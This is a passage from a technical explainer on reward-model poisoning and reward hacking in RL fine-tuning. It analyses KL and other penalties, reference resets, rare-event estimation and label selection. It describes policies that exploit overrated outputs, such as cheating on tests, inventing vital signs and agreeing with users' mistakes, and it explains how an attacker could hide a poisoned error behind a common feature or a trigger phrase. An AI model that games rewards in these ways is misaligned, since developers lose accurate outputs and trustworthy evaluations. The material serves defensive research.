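Some training code aims for a budget by adjusting the coefficient as it goes. *PowerGenie* (2026), on models that design power converters, updates it by the rule

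new β = β × exp(α(KL − target))

where α sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.1 and a target of 10 nats, a measured divergence of 15 would multiply β by 1.65. The rule also lowers β when the divergence is under the target, so a policy that has run out of genuine improvements faces a weaker and weaker penalty on exploiting errors. *PowerGenie* keeps β between a minimum and a maximum. Once β reaches its maximum, the rule is a fixed coefficient again, and a large enough error can push the policy past the target.

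### Resetting the reference policy

Every formula so far assumes a fixed reference policy. Some recipes periodically replace it with the current policy, which restarts the penalty from zero. *DeepSeek-R1* did so every 400 steps. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly updates the reference policy as part of a method that scored up to 6 percentage points higher than DAPO on competition mathematics.

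If each round of training reaches its optimum, the first round multiplies the original probabilities by exp(r/β), the second multiplies the result by exp(r/β) again, and so on. After k rounds,

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(kr/β)

which is the optimum for a coefficient of β/k and the original reference policy. An error that persists through all k rounds shifts the log-odds of its region by kδ/β.

Suppose the region has a prior mass of one in a million and a clean deficit of zero, with δ = 1 and β = 0.5. Its probability is 7 in a million after one round, 2.2% after five, 55% after seven and 90% after eight. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 rounds, so its nominal coefficient at the end was 0.001/26, or about 0.00004.

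Resets also make an error harder to undo. Correcting the reward restores the clean optimum if the reference policy is fixed, but resets make the shift from the corrupted rounds part of the reference policy. If the developer in this example repaired the reward after five rounds, the region's probability would stay at 2.2% instead of returning to one in a million. Later rounds would reduce that probability only if the clean reward disfavored the region.

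Repeated rounds of training that reset the reference policy weaken a KL budget even more. One round with a budget of 3 nats limits the one-in-a-million region to a probability of 26%. If the next round starts from that policy, raising the probability to 100% requires only 1.35 nats, which is within the same budget. Reaching 100% from the original reference policy would require 13.8 nats.

Song and Zhu measured how closely real training follows the β/k rule. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model for eight rounds to choose the next step in two tasks, one with 8 possible states and the other with 12, which were small enough to estimate every probability by sampling. For two tilts of the same reference policy, the KL divergences in both directions add up to the difference in 1/β times the difference in average reward. Song and Zhu used this identity to infer the coefficient that each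 policy actually matched. After eight rounds at 0.375, the rule gives a nominal coefficient of 0.047, but the policies looked like tilts at about 0.14 in one task and 0.16 in the other, roughly 3 and 3.5 times the nominal value. At coefficients of 1.5 or more, the inferred and nominal values nearly agreed. Song and Zhu attribute the gap at lower coefficients to the limited number of training steps, which suggests that policies from long runs have moved less than their tiny nominal coefficients imply.

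### Why resets can beat a lower coefficient

Under the β/k rule, a smaller coefficient should achieve anything that resets can. Ackermann and colleagues derive this rule, then report an experiment whose results depart from it. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts. In place of human judgment, they used a large "gold" reward model to label the comparisons that trained a smaller proxy reward model, and later to measure the true quality of the summaries.

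One run used β = 0.06 and a fixed reference policy. The other used β = 0.3 and reset the reference policy every 200 steps, which should match the first run after five rounds. The proxy rewards were similar at the point of comparison, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. No fixed coefficient the team tried did as well. Against reference summaries, the model's win rate was 78.1% with resets and 62.2% without. Two of the other three models also did better with resets, and the third, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored about the same either way (82.0% and 82.5%).

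Another experiment kept the original reference policy and lowered the coefficient to β/i in round i. In theory this has the same optimum as resetting the reference policy every round. It did better than a constant coefficient but not as well as resets, so the advantage of resets over this schedule must come from the path training takes.

Their explanation is based on how sharply the reward changes around the policy. If two similar responses get very different proxy scores, and true quality varies smoothly, at least one of the scores must be wrong. A policy that settles on a sharp peak of the proxy reward is therefore likely to be exploiting an error. In the experiment, the size of the gradient jumped after each reset, then fell once the reward had leveled off. The policy's sensitivity to small random changes in its parameters and the proxy's error on the policy's own outputs fell with it.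 Each new round therefore began in a region where the proxy was more accurate, and the penalty kept the policy near that region. Longer rounds worked better but required more compute.

To test the idea directly, Ackermann and colleagues removed the KL penalty and penalized the size of the gradient instead. On a set of general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way won 59.2% of comparisons, against 52.8% with a KL penalty, 49.2% with resets and 44.2% with neither. The gradient penalty's result supports the explanation. Resets did worse here than an ordinary KL penalty, so their advantage in summarization does not carry over to every task. The mathematical argument also assumes that responses vary continuously, but text is discrete.

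Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method may favor flat maxima that are wrong, although they did not observe any. An attacker could well create one by raising the scores of a whole class of responses by the same amount. Similar responses within the class would still get similar scores, so there would be no sharp peak to avoid. Resets would then multiply the log-odds shift by k without the gain in accuracy that made up for it in the summarization runs.

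## The reference model's probability of the poisoned outputs

The same reward error can dominate the optimal policy or have no visible effect, depending on how much probability the reference policy assigns to the poisoned region. This probability is hard to guess. It may be a few percent or less than one in 10⁵⁰⁰, and ordinary testing can't distinguish between most values in that range.

### One string or a whole class of responses

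Kwa and colleagues searched for token strings that a reward model overrates. The best one they found was 133 tokens long and scored 2.24, while ordinary responses averaged 0.33. Its log-probability under the reference policy was about −1,340, or about 10 nats per token. This is equivalent to a probability of one in 24,000 for each token, hardly better than picking tokens at random. A policy that used the string in 1% of its responses would gain about 0.02 in average reward and add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the reference policy.

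Agreeing with a user's mistake is at the other extreme. In Dandapanthula and colleagues' trivia task, the reference policy gave the user's wrong answer 3.1% of the time.

By the takeover formula, a region with prior mass m reaches even odds when (δ − g)/β equals log((1 − m)/m). The table gives the required (δ − g)/β for both cases and for one ordinary answer of 133 tokens, assuming that the reference policy assigns each token a fairly high probability, with a negative log-probability of 1 nat per token.

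| Poisoned region | Required (δ − g)/β | Excess error at β = 0.1 | Excess error at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The optimized string | 1,340 | 134 | 1.34 |
| One ordinary answer of 133 tokens | 133 | 13.3 | 0.133 |
| Agreement with the user's mistake | 3.4 | 0.34 | 0.0034 |

The string needs about 390 times as much excess error as the habit. Even one particular natural answer needs 39 times as much, because any particular long text is very unlikely. Agreement is common only because so many different texts count as agreement. If each had a probability of e^(−133), about 10⁵⁶ of them would add up to 3.1%.

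An attacker is therefore much better off attaching the error to a common feature than to a particular text. The feature is also easier to teach. If the reward model fits its labels exactly and the clean labels are neutral, an excess of 0.34 requires only 59% of labels to favor agreement, while an excess of 134 would require more than 10⁵⁸ labels, nearly all favoring the same response. But an error attached to a common feature is easier to find. A sample of 100 responses has a 96% chance of containing at least one that agrees with the mistake, though somebody would still have to notice that its score was too high.

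With a very weak penalty, the string's low reference probability matters much less. At β = 0.001, a coefficient that several recent runs use, the string needs a reward advantage of 1.34, and it beats the average response by 1.9. It would probably still lose, because at that coefficient it has to compete with the best ordinary responses, not the average one. Kwa and colleagues note that selecting high-scoring ordinary responses gains far more reward for the same KL divergence.

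### What a clean sample rules out

A tester can measure prior mass by sampling from the reference policy and counting how often the poisoned outputs appear. If a response has probability m, the chance that it never appears in n samples is (1 − m)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when m is about 3/n, so if the response doesn't appear in n samples, the tester can say with 95% confidence that m is below 3/n.

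With n = 10,000, the bound is 0.03%. If m equals that bound, the clean reward neither favors nor disfavors the region, δ = 1 and β = 0.1, then the error multiplies the region's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the poisoned optimum produces responses in the region 87% of the time. The reference model can therefore give no bad responses in 10,000 samples even when the poisoned optimum gives bad responses to most requests.

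To guarantee that the poisoned optimum produces outputs in the region at most 1% of the time, the tester needs about 300 × e^(δ/β) clean samples. For δ = 1, that is 44,000 at β = 0.2, 6.5 million at β = 0.1 and 144 billion at β = 0.05. Because the number grows exponentially as the penalty weakens, drawing enough samples is practical only for strong penalties or small errors.

These samples must all come from the same prompt. If a tester draws one response to each of 10,000 prompts and sees nothing wrong, the 0.03% bound applies only to the average over prompts. The reference policy could still misbehave half the time on three of those prompts, because single draws from those three would all look fine one time in eight.

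### Reweighting reference samples

A tester who has the corrupted scores can do more than count. The optimal policy is a reweighted reference policy, so samples from the reference policy can stand in for samples from the optimum if sample i gets the weight

w_i = exp(r_i/β) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β)

The sum of the weights of the samples in the region estimates its probability under the poisoned optimum. This requires no training, and the same samples can be reused for every β.

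Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used this method in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, with 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. They trained small reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a much larger one, tilted the reference policy toward the small models' scores, and measured the true reward with the large model. The highest achievable true reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That curve explained 97–99% of the variation when the labels had no noise, and about 95% when they were noisy.

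Responses outside the pool get no weight, so the method cannot detect errors on responses the reference policy produces less than about once in 8,192 tries. The reweighted distribution also can't be more than log 8,192, or about 9 nats, from the original pool, however small β is. The smooth curve Aouad and colleagues found is therefore evidence about errors on responses the reference policy produces fairly often.

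When the poisoned region is rare, the estimate is usually zero and occasionally far too high. Suppose the region has a prior mass of one in a million, δ = 1 and β = 0.1, with all other scores equal. Its true probability under the poisoned optimum is 2.2%. A pool of 8,192 samples misses the region 99.2% of the time, giving an estimate of zero. If one poisoned response turns up, it receives 73% of the weight. A tester who sees so much weight on a single sample can tell that the estimate is unreliable, but a pool that missed the region shows no sign of a problem.

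### Estimating rarer outputs

Importance sampling is the standard way to estimate the probability of rarer events. The tester samples from a second distribution, called the proposal, that produces the event often, and weights each occurrence by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses this method to estimate the probability that a model's response to one fixed prompt is harmful. EleutherAI, a research group, applies it to reward hacks by reasoning models. Its researchers start the model's reasoning with a passage about exploiting the problem, because they assume that a model that hacks will usually have reasoned about it first.

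In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a related problem on small transformers, where the input is random and the model always outputs its top-ranked token. Importance sampling beat a method that extrapolated from the model's internal activations, and both beat plain sampling. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied the same problem in models of one to four layers, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced them and returned zero, while the extrapolation method tended to overestimate. Their method, which approaches the event through a series of easier thresholds, had less bias, but the extrapolation method still scored better when the evaluation heavily penalized underestimates.

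Estimating m as zero is by far the worst of these mistakes, because it implies that no reward error could make the region common. Other mistakes change the threshold little. An estimate of m that is wrong by a factor of 10 shifts the region's log-odds by 2.3, which changes the reward error needed for a takeover by only 0.23 at β = 0.1.

By that standard, some current methods are already useful. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a copy of the model until it produces the event often, then use that copy as the proposal. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events below 10⁻⁷ on the smaller model, 95% of estimates were typically within 1.2 orders of magnitude of the truth, a factor of about 16. At β = 0.1, this is an uncertainty of 0.28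 in the takeover error. Once the copy had been trained, each estimate took only 128 samples.

The ideal proposal would raise the probability of every form of the event by the same factor. If the copy learns to produce one form but rarely produces another, the second may never appear in the samples, and the estimate will usually be too low. Yang and colleagues warn that they cannot use the observed weights to verify coverage of forms they never saw.

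Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, generate many responses in parallel from the original model, without a separate proposal distribution. At intervals they pause and sort the unfinished texts into groups. They copy texts in groups with few members and remove some from crowded groups, while keeping the total probability assigned to each group the same. This directs more computation to responses with unusual beginnings and keeps the estimate unbiased.

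For one prompt, a 33-million-parameter story model had about a one in 80,000 chance of producing a toxic story. Over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, the average estimate under the better settings was within 5% of the true probability. Individual runs were much less reliable. Even in the best setting, the standard deviation of their estimates was 1.6 times the true probability. On Llama-3.1-8B, a more realistic model, the average errors were 14–26%, but the harmful responses were much more likely, with probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%. None of these studies checked estimates near one in a million on a model of that size, because checking them takes so many samples.

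Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of widening the definition of the event after sampling. They lowered the toxicity threshold, which made the event about seven times as common, and reused the old samples. Estimates from two proposal-based methods were then about 60% off because their proposals targeted the narrower event, while most of the weighted-ensemble estimates stayed within 3%. This matters for poisoning because a tester rarely knows the exact boundaries of the poisoned region.

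### Choosing which outputs to label

All of these methods need a description of the event. A developer who suspects the reward but doesn't know which responses it overrates has to find the errors first, usually by paying experts to label some outputs. Dandapanthula and colleagues ask which outputs those should be. (Their values of β are again converted.)

In their model of one good output and K bad ones, the bad outputs share a small prior mass ε, and the judge scores them γ instead of −1. This judge looks accurate on typical outputs. With ε = 1% and γ = 0.5, its mean squared error over the reference policy's outputs is 0.02, yet the bad outputs take over at β = 0.11.

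Each label corrects the score of only one output. Correcting only some of the bad outputs accomplishes little, because the tilt shifts probability to the ones that remain. Suppose K = 100, ε = 1%, γ = 1 and β = 0.1. The optimal policy under the judge's scores then produces bad outputs 99.6% of the time. After experts correct 99 of the 100 bad outputs, the last one still makes up 69% of the responses.

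The developer therefore has to find nearly all of the bad outputs. As with collecting a set of cards, the last few take longest to find. Even sampling only bad outputs would require on the order of K log K labels. Sampling from the reference policy requires 1/ε times as many, because most samples are the good output.

Dandapanthula and colleagues propose drawing from an envelope distribution instead. They assume that the true reward differs from the suspect judge's by a limited amount, and for each output they find the highest probability that any reward within that limit could give it. They do this by adding σ/β to the output's log-odds under the policy that is optimal for the judge, where σ is the largest error the assumption allows for that output. Normalizing these probabilities gives the envelope. It gives more weight to outputs that could become common if the judge were wrong about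 them, and it minimizes the worst case of the coverage factor in their bound on the loss. In the model above, K log K labels from the envelope are enough, up to a constant factor.

In the trivia task, tilting toward the uncorrected judge at β = 0.25 raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. To test the envelope, the researchers sampled from the two possible answers to each of 58 questions, replaced the judge's scores for the sampled answers with correct scores, and recomputed the tilt exactly.

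Labeling 256 samples drawn from the reference policy left the error rate at 33.5%, because 97% of those samples were correct answers. Labeling 256 samples from the envelope reduced it to 2.1%, below the original model's rate. Labeling all 116 answers reduced it to 0.06%. This took about 450 draws from the envelope or more than 14,000 from the reference policy, a ratio of about 32, which is close to 1/ε.

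A smaller budget of 64 labels gives these error rates at different penalty strengths:

| β | No labels | 64 labels from the reference policy | 64 labels from the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 12.6% | 12.3% | 7.0% |
| 0.25 | 37.7% | 37.4% | 20.3% |
| 0.125 | 89.5% | 87.3% | 47.3% |

Labels from the reference policy hardly help at any penalty strength. Raising the penalty from 0.25 to 1 helps more than using 64 well-chosen labels at 0.25, but it also reduces the judge's influence on the policy where the judge is right.

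In the second experiment, which involves real training, Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, and a Qwen3-8B judge scored them for completeness. The judge gave credit for recorded vital signs without checking whether anyone had measured them. It gave full marks to a note that lists a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and three other invented measurements, although the doctor in the transcript says only that the vital signs look normal.

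Only 1.6% of the untrained model's notes invented three or more vital signs, so a random sample of eight notes has an 88% chance of containing none. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Terra stand in for a physician and label eight notes, then had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the judge's instructions to fix its disagreements with Terra's labels. They then trained the model with DPO against the revised judge.

After 128 updates, 19.8% of notes had three or more invented vital signs when the eight notes used to revise the judge's instructions came from the reference policy, and 1.0% did when they came from the envelope. The stand-in physician's quality rating fell from 0.651 to 0.563 in the first case and was 0.658 in the second. After 32 updates, both shares were 0.5%, so an early check would have missed the difference. Both sets of revised instructions told the judge not to credit unsupported claims, but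 the set based on envelope samples gave the lowest score for any invented measurement, while the other only capped or reduced the score.

The result comes from three training runs, and the interval for the difference is wide, from about 5 to 41 percentage points. An earlier version with older models, run once, gave a result in the same direction. Severe fabrication rose from 0.8% to 22% with the original judge. It was 17% after revision with reference samples and 0.2% after revision with envelope samples.

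Much of the benefit may come simply from looking at the judge's optimum. After 64 updates on the clinical task, severe fabrications appeared in 29 of 192 notes with reference labels, 4 with envelope labels, and 1 with labels drawn directly from a model trained against the uncorrected judge. The envelope does better when the judge overrates several rare outputs by different amounts, because the policy then concentrates on the most overrated one and rarely produces the others. So far the evidence for this is a simulation with at most 17 outputs.

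For a suspected poisoning, the practical lesson is to train a trial policy against the reward and inspect its outputs. This requires an extra training run and the right prompts. If the error applies only after a trigger phrase, testing the trial policy on other prompts won't reveal the error. The envelope's guarantee holds only if the true reward is as close to the judge's as the developer assumed, which Dandapanthula and colleagues say typically cannot be verified.

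### When the reference policy is contaminated

The reference policy's probability of the poisoned outputs can vary within a model family, because developers usually fine-tune a model on example responses before reinforcement learning and use the result as the reference policy. Suppose another model wrote the examples, and 1% of its programming solutions cheat by making the test function always report success. A model that learns to match the examples will cheat about 1% of the time. If it cheated once in a million responses before fine-tuning, its log-odds of cheating have risen by 9.2 before the reward has any effect.

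Increasing the prior mass on the poisoned outputs affects the optimum in the same way as increasing their reward error. Multiplying small prior odds by 1,000 has the same effect as adding β log 1,000 to the reward error, which is 0.69 at β = 0.1 but only 0.007 at β = 0.001. Contaminated examples therefore help an attacker most when the penalty is strong. A strong penalty also helps preserve the contamination, because it penalizes the policy for departing from the reference policy, even where the reference policy behaves badly.

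A developer who distrusts the fine-tuning data could measure the penalty from the model before fine-tuning. The optimum depends on the reference policy and not on where training starts, so the reference probability of cheating would return to one in a million. The penalty would then also penalize everything useful the examples had taught.

A reference policy can give bad outputs too much probability even if its training data contains no bad examples. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers a reference policy that imitates a trusted person but is uncertain about what that person would do. A Bayesian imitator averages over its hypotheses about the person, weighted by their plausibility. In an unfamiliar situation, some plausible hypotheses may allow an action that the person would never take, and the average then gives that action a substantial probability.

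For example, suppose the trusted person would take some harmful action with probability 10⁻¹². The imitator is 99% sure of this but gives 1% to a hypothesis under which the person certainly would take it, so its average probability for the action is 1%. A policy that always takes the action has a KL divergence of 27.6 nats from the person's policy, but only 4.6 nats from the imitator's. At β = 0.1, using the imitator as the reference instead of the person therefore lowers the excess error needed for a takeover from 2.8 to 0.46.

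The paper sums up the penalty toward such an imitator as "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do". It recommends a pessimistic imitator, which assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any sufficiently plausible hypothesis. In the example, that probability is 10⁻¹², as long as the 99% hypothesis is among those considered. The rule then becomes "Don't do anything I might never do". Under suitable conditions, the penalty is at least as strong as one measured against the trusted person.

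The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a human for help. If the plausible hypotheses disagree about everything, every action may get a probability of zero, and then no policy is close to the reference. The paper acknowledges that the continuing need for human oversight could be a significant drawback.

None of this changes the formula, which uses the imitator's own probabilities. Even if the people who wrote the training text would never behave a certain way, the imitator's probability of that behavior may not be small. Language models are not exact Bayesian imitators, so the probability they give such behavior should be measured, preferably on unfamiliar prompts, such as those containing a trigger phrase that appears in no honest data.

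## What the penalty guarantees against a wrong reward, and how other penalties compare

Some researchers defend the KL penalty as a protection against wrong rewards, and a theorem supports them. The penalized objective equals the lowest average reward that a policy could earn if the training reward were wrong within certain limits, so maximizing the objective also maximizes this worst case. The theorem covers some poisoned rewards, but it protects only the average reward, and a harmful output can become thousands of times more common without lowering the average much.

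### The penalized objective as a worst case

Let r be the training reward and e(y) the amount by which it overstates the clean reward of response y, so that the clean reward is r − e. Suppose the errors satisfy

E_ref[exp(e/β)] ≤ 1

where E_ref is an average over the reference policy's responses. Then for every policy π,

E[r − e] ≥ E[r] − β KL(π || π_ref)

The proof reuses the algebra behind the exponential tilt. Let π_e be the reference policy tilted by e. Then

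β KL(π || π_ref) − E[e] = β KL(π || π_e) − β log E_ref[exp(e/β)]

The first term on the right is never negative, and under the condition on the errors, subtracting the second term cannot make the right side negative. The right side is zero when e = β log(π/π_ref), so an error that meets the condition can make the clean reward as low as the penalized objective.

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, reached a general form of this result through convex duality, which rewrites a convex penalty as the maximum over a family of linear functions. An imaginary adversary may choose any reward but is penalized for departing from the given one. When the policy has an entropy penalty, the adversary's penalty grows exponentially with the amount by which the given reward exceeds the adversary's. They also prove that the best policy under the policy penalty is a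 best policy for the adversary's reward without that penalty.

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, turned the penalty into the set of allowed errors given above (their β is the inverse of the one here). Against the optimal policy, the worst adversary lowers high rewards and raises low ones until all are equal. In the earlier three-response example at β = 1, that common value is 0.56. The flattering response, which scores 2, may be overrated by 1.44, as long as the plain response is underrated by 0.56 and the detailed one is overrated by no more than 0.44. A weaker penalty guarantees a higher minimum reward, but only against smaller errors. At β = 0.25, the common value is 1.27, and the flattering response may be overrated by only 0.73.

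Eysenbach and Levine's earlier analysis suggested that a stronger penalty could reduce robustness. Brekelmans and colleagues trace that finding to the use of entropy instead of KL divergence from a uniform policy. The two differ by a constant, which doesn't change the best policy but does change the value that the theorem guarantees.

### Which poisoned rewards fall within the limits

If the error is δ on a poisoned region with prior mass m and zero elsewhere, the condition becomes m e^(δ/β) + 1 − m ≤ 1, which fails for every positive δ. A training reward that overstates some responses can satisfy the condition only if it understates others.

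The theorem still gives a weaker promise. Without the condition on the errors, the same algebra gives

E[r − e] ≥ E[r] − β KL(π || π_ref) − β log(1 − m + m e^(δ/β))

The last term is an allowance for the error. At β = 0.1, it has these values:

| Prior mass | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 | δ = 1.5 | δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.00001 | 0.002 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.54 | 1.04 | 1.54 |

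The allowance stays small until δ approaches β log(1/m), which is 1.38 for the rarer region and 0.46 for the other. Beyond this threshold, each extra point of error lowers the guaranteed reward by about a point. The threshold is almost exactly the error above which more than half of the optimal policy's responses fall in a region with no clean deficit. At β = 0.001, the threshold for the rarer region falls to 0.014.

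The heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues studied get no guarantee, because the average of exp(e/β) is infinite at every β.

Errors that only lower scores always satisfy the condition. For example, if an attacker lowers the score of every refusal, the clean reward is at least as high as the training reward and the theorem holds trivially. But this attack changes the policy exactly as raising all the other scores would, so the model may stop refusing even though the guarantee still holds.

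### A minimum reward does not limit harmful outputs

Suppose that the prior mass is one in a million, δ = 1, β = 0.1 and the clean reward is zero for every response. The poisoned optimum produces the region 2.2% of the time, about 22,000 times as often as the reference policy. Its penalized objective and the allowance are both 0.0022, so the theorem gives a lower bound of zero on the average clean reward. The policy's average clean reward is exactly zero, so the bound is tight. However, the bound does not reflect the 22,000-fold increase, because the clean reward is no lower in the region than elsewhere.

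Giving harmful outputs a very low clean reward doesn't solve the problem. If the clean reward is −10 on the region and the attacker raises it to 1, the policy is the same as before and its average clean reward is −0.22. But the error is now 11 and the allowance is 9.62, so the theorem guarantees only that the average is above −9.62. When an output's clean reward is lower, the attacker needs a larger error to make it attractive, and the larger error weakens the guarantee.

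The guarantee holds for any policy, even one that is still far from the optimum after training, and it doesn't require knowing where the errors are, as long as they satisfy the condition. Brekelmans and colleagues claim robustness only in the sense of a lower bound on expected reward. A developer who wants to limit one kind of output needs a bound on that output's probability. For a fixed coefficient, that bound depends on the shape of the penalty.

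### The optimum under other penalties

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls KL divergence the most popular regularizer as of 2026, and says that many alternatives appear in the literature and then disappear in the next generation of models. Most proposed replacements belong to a family called f-divergences. An f-divergence is the average of f(w) over the reference policy's responses, where w = π(y)/π_ref(y) is the factor by which training multiplies a response's probability and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0.

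At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another must leave the objective unchanged. This requires r − β f′(w) to equal the same constant λ for every response that keeps some probability, so w solves f′(w) = (r − λ)/β. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) states this result for divergences that keep every probability above zero. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) extends it to chi-squared divergence, which can reduce a probability to zero.

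| Penalty | f(w) | Multiplier w at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| KL | w log w | exp((r − λ)/β − 1) |
| Half chi-squared | ½(w − 1)² | 1 + (r − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative |
| Forward KL | −log w | β/(λ − r) |

The constant λ makes the probabilities sum to 1, and its value differs between penalties. Forward KL is KL(π_ref || π), which averages over the reference policy's responses instead of the trained policy's. The factor of one half makes the chi-squared penalty agree with the other two for small changes from the reference policy.

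Under half chi-squared, λ is the reference policy's average reward, provided that no probability reaches zero. With a clean reward of zero everywhere, the region's probability is therefore

q = m + m(1 − m)δ/β

The multiplier grows linearly with δ/β instead of exponentially. Under forward KL, λ must exceed the highest reward, and a very rare region ends up with probability close to 1 − β/δ, regardless of its prior mass, whenever δ is clearly larger than β.

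These are the region's probabilities with a prior mass of one in a million and β = 0.1:

| Reward error | KL | Half chi-squared | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00011% | 0.00011% | 0.00011% |
| 0.5 | 0.015% | 0.0006% | 80% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.0011% | 90% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 0.0021% | 95% |

For half of the responses to fall in the region, the reward error must be 1.38 under a KL penalty, about 50,000 under half chi-squared and 0.2 under forward KL.

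The forward KL result arises because the penalty mainly measures how much less likely a policy makes the reference policy's usual responses. Suppose a policy gives the region 90% of its responses and shrinks every ordinary response to a tenth of its former probability. Forward KL averages log(π_ref/π) over the reference policy's responses, which are almost all ordinary, so the divergence is log 10, or 2.3 nats, and the penalty is 0.23. The policy gains 0.9 in reward. The region's rarity under the reference policy hardly affects this penalty, because the average barely includes the region. Ordinary KL averages over the new policy's responses, and its penalty for the same policy is 1.2, more than the gain, while the half chi-squared penalty is 40,500.

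Forward KL does prevent the policy from giving ordinary responses zero probability, since the divergence would then be infinite. Here it keeps the remaining 10% of the probability on them.

Jensen-Shannon divergence, another member of the family, is worse still in this example. In the form that Wu and colleagues use, it cannot exceed 2 log 2, so at β = 0.1 the penalty is at most 0.14 for any policy. The region ends up with over 99.99% of the probability.

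The worst-case theorem has a version for each penalty, in which the allowance is the highest penalized objective that the error could produce on its own. For δ = 1, the allowance is 0.002 under KL, 0.000006 under half chi-squared and 0.67 under forward KL.

### Equal coefficients do not restrain useful learning equally

A penalty's effect depends only on the reward and the reference probability, so it treats a rare correct answer like a rare poisoned one. Suppose that on another prompt the reference policy produces the correct answer once in 1,000 tries, and that this answer scores 1 while all others score 0. The table compares this answer with the poisoned region at δ = 1.

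| Penalty | β | Poisoned region (one in a million) | Correct answer (one in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.1 | 2.2% | 95.7% |
| Half chi-squared | 0.1 | 0.0011% | 1.1% |
| Half chi-squared | 0.001 | 0.1% | 100% |
| Forward KL | 0.1 | 90% | 90% |
| Forward KL | 0.98 | 2.0% | 4.3% |

At β = 0.1, half chi-squared suppresses the poisoned region about 2,000 times more than KL does, but it also prevents nearly all learning. A developer who wants the model to learn the correct answer has to lower β to about 0.001, which reduces the advantage over KL to a factor of about 20. With forward KL in this example, any coefficient strong enough to contain the poisoned region also stops the model from learning the correct answer.

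The lower coefficient is a disadvantage when the poisoned behavior is common. Under half chi-squared, a region with prior mass m receives all of the probability once δ reaches β/m. If the reference policy shows a behavior 1% of the time and β = 0.001, this happens at δ = 0.1. With a KL penalty at β = 0.1, the same error would raise the behavior's probability only to 2.7%. Chi-squared therefore defends well against overrated responses that are much rarer than the useful ones, but poorly against common behaviors such as agreeing with a user's mistake.

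### The case for chi-squared

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue for chi-squared on the grounds that it measures how far a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. A simplified version of their argument uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality:

average error under π ≤ √(E_ref[w²] × E_ref[e²])

The first factor is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, defined without the factor of one half. The second is the mean squared error on reference samples, which training on those samples is meant to reduce. In the example with a 2.2% poisoned optimum, E_ref[w²] is 465 and the mean squared error is one in a million, so the bound is 0.0216, which is also the true average error. The KL divergence of that policy is only 0.19 nats, which suggests little change from the reference, but its large chi-squared divergence means that small errors on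 reference samples may have become much larger.

The shortcut behind DPO fails with a plain chi-squared penalty because that penalty can reduce probabilities to zero. Huang and colleagues therefore add a KL term with the same coefficient. With the combined penalty, the multiplier is at most on the order of 1 + R/β for rewards between 0 and R, whereas under KL alone it can reach the order of exp(R/β). In the example, the combined penalty multiplies the poisoned region's probability by 8.8, compared with 22,000 under KL alone.

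An example illustrates the difference with a reward model whose error comes from limited data, not poisoning. The reference policy gives a safe response worth 0.5 half of the time. Two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each have probability 1/(2n). All remaining responses are worth 0. A dataset of n comparisons has about a 14% chance of including neither rare response, in which case the reward model may assign the reward of 1 to the wrong one.

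With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the KL optimum for the mistaken reward gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time and has an expected true reward of 0.02. The optimum under the combined penalty gives that response 0.5% of the time and has an expected true reward of 0.50. Much of this gap comes from a poor choice of β for KL. With the best β, near 0.145, the KL optimum would reach about 0.47. Huang and colleagues claim that as the dataset grows, the remaining shortfall shrinks exponentially more slowly for DPO than for their method, χPO, even with the best β for each.

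They also trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The win rates are averages over three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

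DPO collapses at β = 0.005, and Huang and colleagues interpret the comparison as showing that χPO is robust to over-optimization. But χPO also stays much closer to the reference policy at the same β, so each row compares a stronger penalty with a weaker one. At their best settings in the table, the two methods differ by 0.7 points, less than the standard error of either. In practice, χPO loses less performance when the developer picks too small a β or trains for too long.

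Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach chi-squared by another route. They assume only that the training reward and the true reward have a correlation ρ over the reference policy's behavior. With both rewards in units of their standard deviations, they prove that

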